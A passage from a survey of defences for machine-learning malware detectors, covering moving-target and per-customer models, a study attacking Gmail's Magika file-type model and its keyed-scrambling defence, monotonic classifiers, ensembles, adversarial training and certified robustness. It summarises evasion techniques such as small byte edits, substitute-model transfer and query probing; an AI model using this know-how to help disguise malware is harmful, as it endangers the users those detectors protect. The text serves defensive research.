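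Any two of the new models shared about 46% of their mistakes. If the same were true of deliberately disguised malware, a file that passed on the attacker's machine would have very roughly an even chance of passing on a particular victim's. That would be a serious obstacle to an attack on one company, but a much smaller one to a criminal who sends the file to thousands. The real chance may also be higher, because the 46% describes ordinary errors. An attacker could buy several licences and look for a file that passes on all of them, which would probably also pass on more of the victims' machines.

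Separate models take a lot of work to test and support. The ten models were similar on average, but their false positive rates ranged from 1.6% to 3.5%, so some customers would have had more than twice as many false alarms as others. A vendor that needs a rate near one in a million would have to check every model on a very large collection of harmless files before release. Local training also requires someone to label the customer's files correctly, and an attacker who can place files on the network might influence what the model learns.

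### Models that change over time

Later researchers proposed a moving-target defence, which changes the model over time instead of between customers. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) argues that a model that never changes but keeps answering queries is a prime target for repeated attacks. The Morphence defence creates several models by altering an original model's weights, and trains some of them on disguised examples. It answers each query with the most confident model's verdict. After a set number of queries, new models replace the old ones.

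*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) switches models more often, picking one for each query. It first selects a varied group from different kinds of candidates, such as decision trees and neural networks, so that a file that fools one model is less likely to fool the others. It can then give the models equal chances of being picked, favour those that performed best in tests, or set the probabilities using game theory, which treats the choice as a contest in which the attacker responds to the defender's strategy.

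The main independent comparison of such defences on malware is by Rashid and Such (2023), who also developed StratDef. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* tested four moving-target defences, two systems in which several models vote, and a single neural network trained on disguised malware, using the same three collections as their work on MalProtect. Their query attack had access only to verdicts, and its average evasion rate was 72% on DREBIN, 69% on SLEIPNIR and 90.3% on AndroZoo. Most defences failed within 100 to 150 queries.

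StratDef's best result was on DREBIN, where the attack evaded it only about 20% of the time. Morphence did slightly better than the other moving-target defences when the attacker could make only a few queries. Both did worse against an attacker who also had the training data and added the features most common in harmless files. That attacker's evasion rate, averaged across all the defences, was 84.6% on DREBIN, 91% on SLEIPNIR and 79.6% on AndroZoo. These rates were also measured in feature space.

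Resistance to transfer attacks did not reliably predict resistance to query attacks. On AndroZoo, fewer than 1% of the files prepared on substitute models evaded StratDef, but the query attack often evaded it. Two other defences, DeepMTD and MTDeep, rarely changed models in practice, because DeepMTD creates new models only when the system is idle and MTDeep's calculation always chose the same model.

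Morphence changes its models, but an attacker can find out when. Rashid and Such submitted the same file 10,000 times and inferred from changes in the verdict that the models changed after about 1,000 queries. An attack that needs 100 queries can therefore finish before the next change. But on a service as busy as Microsoft's was in 2018, all customers together would send 1,000 queries in about 0.04 seconds, far too quickly to prepare new models. Rashid and Such recommend changing models on a schedule that users can't influence and combining this with stateful detection.

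Randomness can also give an attacker extra chances. If a randomised classifier passes a certain malicious file 5% of the time, an attacker who can submit it 20 times has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can directly increase vulnerability to such repetition, and that defenders should avoid it whenever possible.

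How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on whether they are made on a test machine or the victim's. A file that passes by luck on a test machine is of little use if it will probably be caught on the victim's. Files that had evaded StratDef once through the verdict-only query attack did so again in about 54% of attempts on SLEIPNIR and AndroZoo. Successful files always evaded StratDef again on DREBIN, and always evaded every other defence again on all three collections. An attacker could retest a successful file and keep it only if it passed every time. An attacker who can send the same attachment to a victim repeatedly doesn't need a file that always passes.

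Honest customers would also notice the changing answers. Rashid and Such found that StratDef's predictions for the same files varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR. A harmless program might open normally one day and trigger a warning the next, which would be hard for support staff to reproduce or explain. Morphence gave more stable answers but had a higher false positive rate. Keeping one model per customer for a fixed period would avoid the extra chances and most of the inconsistency, and is closer to what Klein and Peters had in mind. An attacker could still study that one model, however.

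### A secret model inside Gmail

The best evidence on keeping a production model different from the one an attacker can study comes from Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that helps identify file types but doesn't detect malware itself. After checking an attachment against signatures, Gmail uses Magika to help choose a suitable scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise it.

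Google had published Magika as open-source software, and Gmail was using the same model. The researchers could therefore calculate which changes would make it misclassify a file without sending any probes to Gmail. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. When the researchers did not require the altered files to still work, changing five bytes caused errors about 90% of the time.

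They then used only changes that kept the files working, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Office documents. Changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, misled it in 90% of cases. With no limit on the number of changes, the attack always succeeded.

With Google's permission, the researchers also sent an altered malicious PDF between their own Gmail accounts, and Gmail delivered it. This shows that the attack could work against the whole system, but it was one file, chosen because popular antivirus products didn't detect it. The researchers also had to get it past Gmail's other file-type checks, and their method could make a recipient less likely to open it. The 90% therefore measures how often Magika chose the wrong type, and the share of malware that would have reached an inbox is unknown.

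Nasr and colleagues then looked for a private version of Magika that attackers couldn't predict from the public one. They assumed the attacker knew the design and training method and could collect similar files and train many substitute models.

Researchers first retrained the model with a new random seed, the number that determines its starting values and the order of its training data. An attack prepared on one substitute model then succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the actual model. But an attacker can train several substitutes with different seeds and look for changes that fool all of them. With more substitutes, the success rate approached that of an attack using the actual model. Changing the model's design made the attack harder, but training substitutes with varied designs restored much of the lost success rate.

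The researchers next varied which parts of the file the private model read. A single substitute model now did poorly, but a large group of them, up to 4,096, raised the attack's success above 90%. An attacker could also send probe files and learn a little from each verdict, even without seeing scores, about which parts the private model read. Narrowing these down reduced the computing power the attack needed.

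Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered files to the training data, helped against small changes, but nearly every attack succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the model trained on files with up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% with 15. Google scans billions of emails a day, so even the smaller loss could affect many attachments.

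Another method changed the public model instead of the private one. The researchers fine-tuned it to minimise

classification error + λ × similarity to the private model,

where the similarity measures whether the same small changes to a file would mislead both models, and λ sets how much weight it receives. Accuracy stayed about the same, and attacks prepared on the published model transferred less well. Attackers who knew about the method could again overcome it by training more substitutes in the same way.

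The defence that worked best scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the private model sees them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten. The program divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and transforms each block with the key. The model is trained to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can train substitutes with other keys, but what fools them is no longer a good guide to what fools the private model. One round had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file. Additional rounds lowered accuracy noticeably, and full encryption would destroy the patterns that the model needs.

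To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitute models with different keys and seeds, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes by the model, since changing many bytes at random can also mislead it. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

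This is unusually strong evidence for a defence of this kind, because the researchers tested the method against a well-equipped attacker and a large company adopted it. The method is less certain to work for a malware classifier. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it preserves accuracy because file types differ so clearly, and that accuracy might suffer more on harder tasks. Malware and harmless programs can be very similar, and an antivirus vendor can tolerate almost no additional false alarms. The number of changed bytes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because many file formats have room for far more than 50 changes.

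Nasr and colleagues also say that the key protects against transfer attacks but not every attack. An attacker who obtains the key and the model can still calculate which changes will work. An attacker without them can query the deployed system directly, and a large enough search can still succeed. In the study's tests, a direct search did better than the transfer attack. Such a search would send many related files through Google's servers, where a detector could look for the series. The study doesn't measure how many queries the search would take or whether Google would notice them.

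## Making the classifier harder to evade

A more robust classifier makes query attacks take longer, which makes them easier to notice. In the earlier model of probing, halving the share of variants that pass lowered the attacker's chance of succeeding unnoticed from 29% to 17% with the same monitoring. Each additional failure also gives the vendor another version of the malware to compare with the others. Robustness matters even more on the customer's computer, where the vendor can't see the testing.

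### Monotonic classifiers

A monotonic classifier makes it useless to disguise malware by adding harmless content. If a file *x′* has every feature of *x*, and perhaps others, then

*f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*),

where *f* is the malware score.

Suppose a model considers three features, each either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). *A* means that the program reads saved passwords, *B* that it sends data to an unfamiliar server, and *C* that it contains code from a popular game. An ordinary model might compute

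score = 3*A* + 2*B* − 4*C*

and block any program that scores 4 or more. A password stealer with *A* and *B* scores 5, so the model blocks it. If the attacker adds the game code, the score falls to 1 and the program passes. A monotonic model can't have negative weights, so *C* counts for nothing and the score stays at 5. The attacker can still get through by removing or hiding *B*, which lowers the score to 3. The stolen passwords have to leave the computer somehow, but the attacker only needs a way of sending them that the feature doesn't capture.

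The same example shows why monotonic models detect less malware. A genuine game that saves passwords and contacts its own server has all three features. The ordinary model scores it 1, but the monotonic model scores it 5, the same as the password stealer. To avoid the false alarm, the vendor would have to raise the threshold above 5, which would also let the stealer through.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues examined the 13 categories of features in an existing classifier to see which an attacker could easily change. They kept eight categories, with about 100,000 of the 200,000 features. Most of these are easy to change in only one direction. For example, a program can easily open extra files, but ransomware has to open the files it encrypts. The researchers dropped features such as network addresses, which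 attackers can change at will.

A monotonic model can use evidence that a file is harmless if attackers can't fake it. A malware author can't easily get a signature from Microsoft, for example, though anyone can strip a signature from a program. Incer and colleagues set a feature to 1 when a trusted publisher's signature is missing, so that removing a signature can only raise the score. They limited the feature to well-known publishers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malware in the training data.

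The researchers used 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on earlier scans and tested on the 40,000 that followed. On average, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless files. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless files. The difference in detection ranged from about 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the date.

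Incer and colleagues recovered most of this loss by calling a file malware if either classifier flagged it. In one test, a monotonic model detected 56% of the malware and an ordinary model detected 69%. Together they detected 73%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker who evades the ordinary model by adding content still has to get past the monotonic model, which detected 56% on its own.

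That protection depends on the researchers' judgement of what is hard to change. Many of their features came from running the file in a sandbox. Malware that recognises the sandbox and stays inactive would remove most of those features at once, and the Anubis submissions show that malware authors test such checks. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to the log of a program's actions, where each new line can only raise the score. Harmless activity can't offset malicious activity, and malware on a customer's machine must eventually act to do any damage.

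### Features that attackers can only increase

A monotonic model offers no guarantee if added content can lower the value of one of its features. Features that measure proportions, such as how often each byte value occurs in a file, can fall this way because new content reduces the share of every byte value it doesn't contain. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved that a classifier resists a given set of changes if it is monotonic and those changes can only increase its feature values.

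The researchers then ran eight automatic attacks on 200 detected malware programs for each of several models. With the features of an older version of *EMBER2024*, which include byte frequencies, a monotonic model withstood every attack for 73.5% of the programs, compared with 75.0% for an ordinary model of the same type, so making the model monotonic brought no benefit. When the monotonic model used 40 features that the researchers chose because they are hard to reduce, no attack evaded it.

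However, the ordinary model also withstood every attack for 99.0% of the programs when it used those 40 features, and it was much better at telling malware from harmless software. It scored a randomly chosen malware file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92.3% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the monotonic model. Most of the robustness therefore came from choosing suitable features. But each attack was limited to 60 seconds and used no knowledge of the model, so a patient attacker might find weaknesses in the ordinary model that the proof rules out for the monotonic one.

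Choosing the features by hand takes expertise, so Gimenez and colleagues also built a neural network that learns suitable combinations from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the count of each changes but their sum doesn't, so the network can use the sum. It withstood every attack for 96.0% of the programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, and was also slightly better at separating malware from harmless files. It isn't guaranteed to withstand changes that were missing from its examples.

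Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced the cost of monotonicity for Android apps with a model called MalSets. An ordinary neural network adds up the evidence from all of an app's features, so enough harmless features can outweigh the malicious ones. MalSets rates every feature on 200 scales and keeps only the highest rating on each:

score = *b* + *w*₁ × max₁ + … + *w*₂₀₀ × max₂₀₀.

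The weights *w* can't be negative. Another feature can raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it.

MalSets also processes feature names as text, so it can use features that first appeared after its training. This is particularly useful for a monotonic model, which can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features. That problem affected 32% of the malware with a fixed list of 10,000 features and 3% with every feature available.

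Herzog and colleagues tested the model on 30 months of apps, retraining it each month on 400 newly labelled apps. They used five attacks that could each insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None evaded a fully monotonic model. The strongest attack, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the target classifier, evaded all but one of the existing ordinary classifiers at least 95.7% of the time.

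The perfect result was guaranteed, because the attacks only added content. The researchers excluded attacks that remove or obscure malicious features, although they acknowledge that such attacks are feasible and cite one by Scano and colleagues. MalSets might do considerably worse against that attack.

The monotonic restriction also reduced performance substantially. Herzog and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct, up to a maximum of 100. MalSets scored 38.4, compared with 48.1 for a version without the restriction and 23.9 for the best earlier monotonic model. In another test, attackers altered all their malware, and the altered samples entered the monthly retraining. The unrestricted version fell to 36.7 or 30.3, depending on the strength of the attack, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. In these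 tests, the restriction therefore improved performance only when attacks were widespread.

Monotonic models can appear to lose little accuracy on an easier task. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), they were about 99% accurate on a small collection of PDFs. But their false positive rate reached nearly 2%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network, and that difference would matter a great deal to an antivirus vendor.

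| Study | Files | Measure | Ordinary model | Monotonic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues | Windows programs, 2011–2014 | Detection rate at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Gimenez and colleagues | Windows programs, 40 features | Chance that malware scores higher than a harmless file | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Herzog and colleagues | Android apps, 2022–2024 | F1 score | 48.1 | 38.4 |

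### Microsoft's monotonic models and stacked ensembles

Microsoft adopted the idea within a year of Incer and colleagues' paper. It added its first monotonic models to the cloud service in late 2018 and had three in use by 2019. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model would have blocked. The monotonic models detected less malware overall than the ordinary ones, so Microsoft used both.

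Unlike the classifier by Incer and colleagues, these models ignore digital certificates completely. Microsoft pointed out that criminals had impersonated real companies to obtain trusted certificates, and that LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019, was signed with one. The 200,000 devices are good evidence that the models caught malware that the others missed. They don't show how much of that malware attackers had deliberately disguised, and Microsoft didn't report how many false alarms there were.

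Microsoft combines its classifiers in stacked ensembles, in which another model learns how much weight to give each classifier's score. This can weaken the guarantee of a monotonic model. For example, an ensemble might average the scores of a monotonic model and an ordinary one, and block a file at 0.90. If both models score a file at 0.95, the ensemble blocks it. Adding harmless content might then lower the ordinary model's score to 0.30 and the average to 0.63. The file would pass even though the monotonic model's score hadn't changed. The guarantee holds only if the monotonic model can block a file by itself, as in the either-or rule that Incer and colleagues used.

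The main advantage of stacking is that it can recognise malware from several weak signs. In the Canadian attack described earlier, one model's score of 0.99 stood out against several very low ones. Parikh and colleagues also showed the scores for a malicious script, apparently from the same attack, for which no individual model was confident:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy hash | 0.06 |
| Script model | 0.52 |
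| Attributes chosen by analysts | 0.64 |
| First combining model | 0.27 |
| Final combining model | 0.91 |

The last score was high enough to block the script. The attack was small and reached most of its targets within five and a half hours, so analysts had little time to write a detection. One successful case doesn't show how often stacking helps, but Parikh and colleagues also reported that ensembles accounted for 12% of the cloud service's blocks.

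Many of the base models can't score a given file, for example because nobody has run it in a sandbox yet. Microsoft's engineers therefore also include which scores are missing in the combining model's input. In another of their examples, the two base models whose scores appear on the slide gave a file 0.01 and 0.07, but the ensemble gave it 0.92. The slide leaves out some of the models, so the reason for the high score is unclear.

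Parikh and colleagues recommend using base models with different features, training algorithms, training data and settings, so that a disguised file that evades one is less likely to evade the rest. Ten random classifiers hardly lowered the detection rate in their experiment, but this was only a mild test, because an attacker who changes a file can cause many models to make the same mistake. They also concluded that the ensemble withstood the compromise of one base classifier, but they measured this at a false positive rate of 1%, far above what their product could accept.

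How much protection diversity gives depends on how different the models are. McFadden and colleagues took Android apps that had evaded a substitute classifier and tested them, unchanged, on targets that differed from it in design, features and the year of the training data. The apps still passed 41% of the time. Against the one target trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, they passed only 4% of the time. An ensemble of models that learned in similar ways may therefore provide much less protection than would be expected from the number of models. The attack program still evaded the reinforcement-learning target 41% of the time when it could query that target directly.

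### Adversarial training

Vendors can also harden a classifier through repeated rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they attack the classifier, add the samples that evaded it to its training data with the label "malware", and retrain it.

McFadden and colleagues hardened the classifiers with a version of REPLICANT, the attack program from their evasion tests. Because the defender owns the classifier, this version had access to its scores and could query it without limit. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers trained a new attack program against the latest classifier and collected all the evasive samples it found during training. For comparison, they hardened the classifiers with the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which always makes the change that lowers the score most.

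| Attack used in training | Evasion rate of REPLICANT afterwards | Evasion rate of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training with REPLICANT protected classifiers better than training with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, even against that attack itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to REPLICANT trying many different routes while it is still learning, whereas the other attack keeps returning to the same few changes. Individual classifiers varied widely around the average. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack evaded one classifier trained with REPLICANT only 3.7% of the time, but another 51.2%.

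In the first month of testing, the hardened classifiers had an average F1 score of 74.8, compared with 80.4 without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered one classifier's score from 78.7 to 60.8 and slightly raised another's. Over three years, the hardened classifiers averaged slightly higher, at 29.5 compared with 26.7, perhaps because the altered samples had prepared them for some later changes in malware. Both long-term scores are poor, and neither shows how many of the errors were false alarms.

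The protection also doesn't extend to new kinds of changes. In another experiment, the researchers hardened classifiers using only half of the available changes. REPLICANT evaded these classifiers 8.7% of the time when limited to the same changes, but 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. The Gmail study found a similar limit when attackers changed more bytes than the training had covered. A vendor can't know every change that attackers will invent, which is a good reason to collect their actual probes.

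Ordinary retraining can undo some of the protection. McFadden and colleagues updated the classifiers every month with 400 newly labelled apps and measured the average evasion rate over three years.

| Method | F1 score over time | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
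| Both, with another round of adversarial training each month | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Repeating the adversarial training kept almost all the benefit of the updates, but the test used the same attack programs for the whole period. After a single round of hardening, the evasion rate in this test was 0.1%, compared with 9.9% for REPLICANT when it could train against the hardened classifiers. The 0.6% rate therefore probably underestimates how often an attacker who keeps adapting would succeed.

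As in their evasion tests, the researchers didn't build the altered apps, and some of the changes would probably have broken them. Training on such samples may make a classifier less accurate just to protect it against changes that no attacker could use.

Gimenez and colleagues tried adversarial training on Windows programs, adding to the training data 1,033 programs altered by attacks designed to keep the files working. About 95% of attacks then failed, with no loss in the model's ability to separate malware from harmless files. Without adversarial training, the same types of model withstood every attack for only 73.5% to 81% of the programs. The result looks better than the Android one, but the test attacks came from the same software package as the training examples, so it doesn't show how the models would handle an unfamiliar attack.

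### Certified robustness

Certified robustness guarantees that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict on a given file, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. This is stronger evidence than adversarial training provides, which is only that particular attacks failed.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtains such guarantees by random deletion. It makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability. A neural network then classifies what is left of each copy, and the most common result becomes the verdict.

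To see why this limits an attacker, suppose somebody replaces *r* bytes of a malicious file. In a share *p*^*r* of the copies, the random deletions remove all *r* of those bytes, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had changed nothing. The attack can therefore affect at most a share 1 − *p*^*r* of the votes. If a share *μ* of the copies originally received a malware verdict, a majority remains as long as

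*μ* − (1 − *p*^*r*) ≥ 1/2,

which gives

*r* ≤ log(1.5 − *μ*) / log *p*.

The same limit covers inserted and deleted bytes. If the program deletes 99% of the bytes in each copy and 95% of the copies are classified as malware, no edit of up to 59 bytes can change the result. With a simple majority vote, the program must delete about 99.5% of each copy to guarantee the result against edits of up to 128 bytes, even if all the votes agree.

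A neural network can still recognise malware from what is left. The method reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning it classified 91% of the test files correctly and could guarantee those verdicts against any edit of up to 128 bytes. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the program estimates *μ* from a limited number of copies.

The method needed about 1,000 model runs per file. At Microsoft's 2018 query volume, that would be 2.3 trillion runs a day. It also needs the whole file, whereas a cloud query usually contains only a description of the file. A vendor could more realistically use the method on uploaded files that other models flag as suspicious.

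A limit of 128 bytes is very small for a program file. Scano and colleagues' attack on Android apps made unusually small changes, but even a 0.17% increase adds about 1,700 bytes to a one-megabyte app. One of the Windows attacks that Yang and colleagues tested changed or added more than three times as many bytes as the original file contained. Huang, Marchant and colleagues argue that the number of edits is still a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort, because many attacks make small changes one after another. Gimenez and colleagues object that malware authors only need the file to keep working and have little reason to keep the changes small. The objection seems stronger for added content, which takes the attacker almost no effort, than for changes to the malicious code itself.

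Deleting whole machine instructions instead of single bytes can extend the guarantee to larger edits, because replacing a long instruction then counts as one change. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the file's length, which better balances accuracy and guaranteed protection across files of different sizes. With either improvement, the guarantee still covers only a limited number of edits.

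Chunk-based smoothing divides a file into sections, classifies each one, and goes with the majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) used this approach to give three neural networks guarantees against attacks that overwrite part of a file or insert new content. Suppose a simple version classifies 80 of a file's 100 sections as malware. An attacker who overwrites 20 sections can change at most 20 of those results, so at least 60 sections are still classified as malware. But an attacker who can add 81 harmless sections can change the verdict without altering the original 80. A monotonic classifier with suitable features would withstand any number of such additions, but it isn't guaranteed to withstand the removal of even one malicious feature.

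Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, applied smoothing to a Windows program's features instead of its bytes. Their method makes 50 copies of the feature list, removes some groups of features from each, adds random noise to some of the others and takes a vote. In their worked example, 90 of 100 copies receive a malware verdict. After allowing for chance, they put the true share at 0.78 or more. With noise of size 0.3, the guaranteed distance is

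0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.78) ≈ 0.23,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

That distance is hard to translate into changes to a real file. If one feature is a plain count of text strings, adding one string changes it by 1, more than four times the guaranteed distance. It is also doubtful that the guarantee strictly holds. *Position* (2025) gives the standard formula for noise added to the whole input. Giri and colleagues use essentially the same formula, but they delete some features and add no noise to many others.

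The experiments don't settle whether smoothing the classifier stops real evasion. When the researchers used a program to rewrite malware's code without changing what the malware does, the undefended classifier still detected 99.80% of the rewritten files, and the smoothed one detected 99.86%. The difference was large only when the researchers also distorted the features artificially. With 40% of the feature groups affected, the undefended classifier detected 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%, but an attacker might not be able to produce those distortions in a working program.
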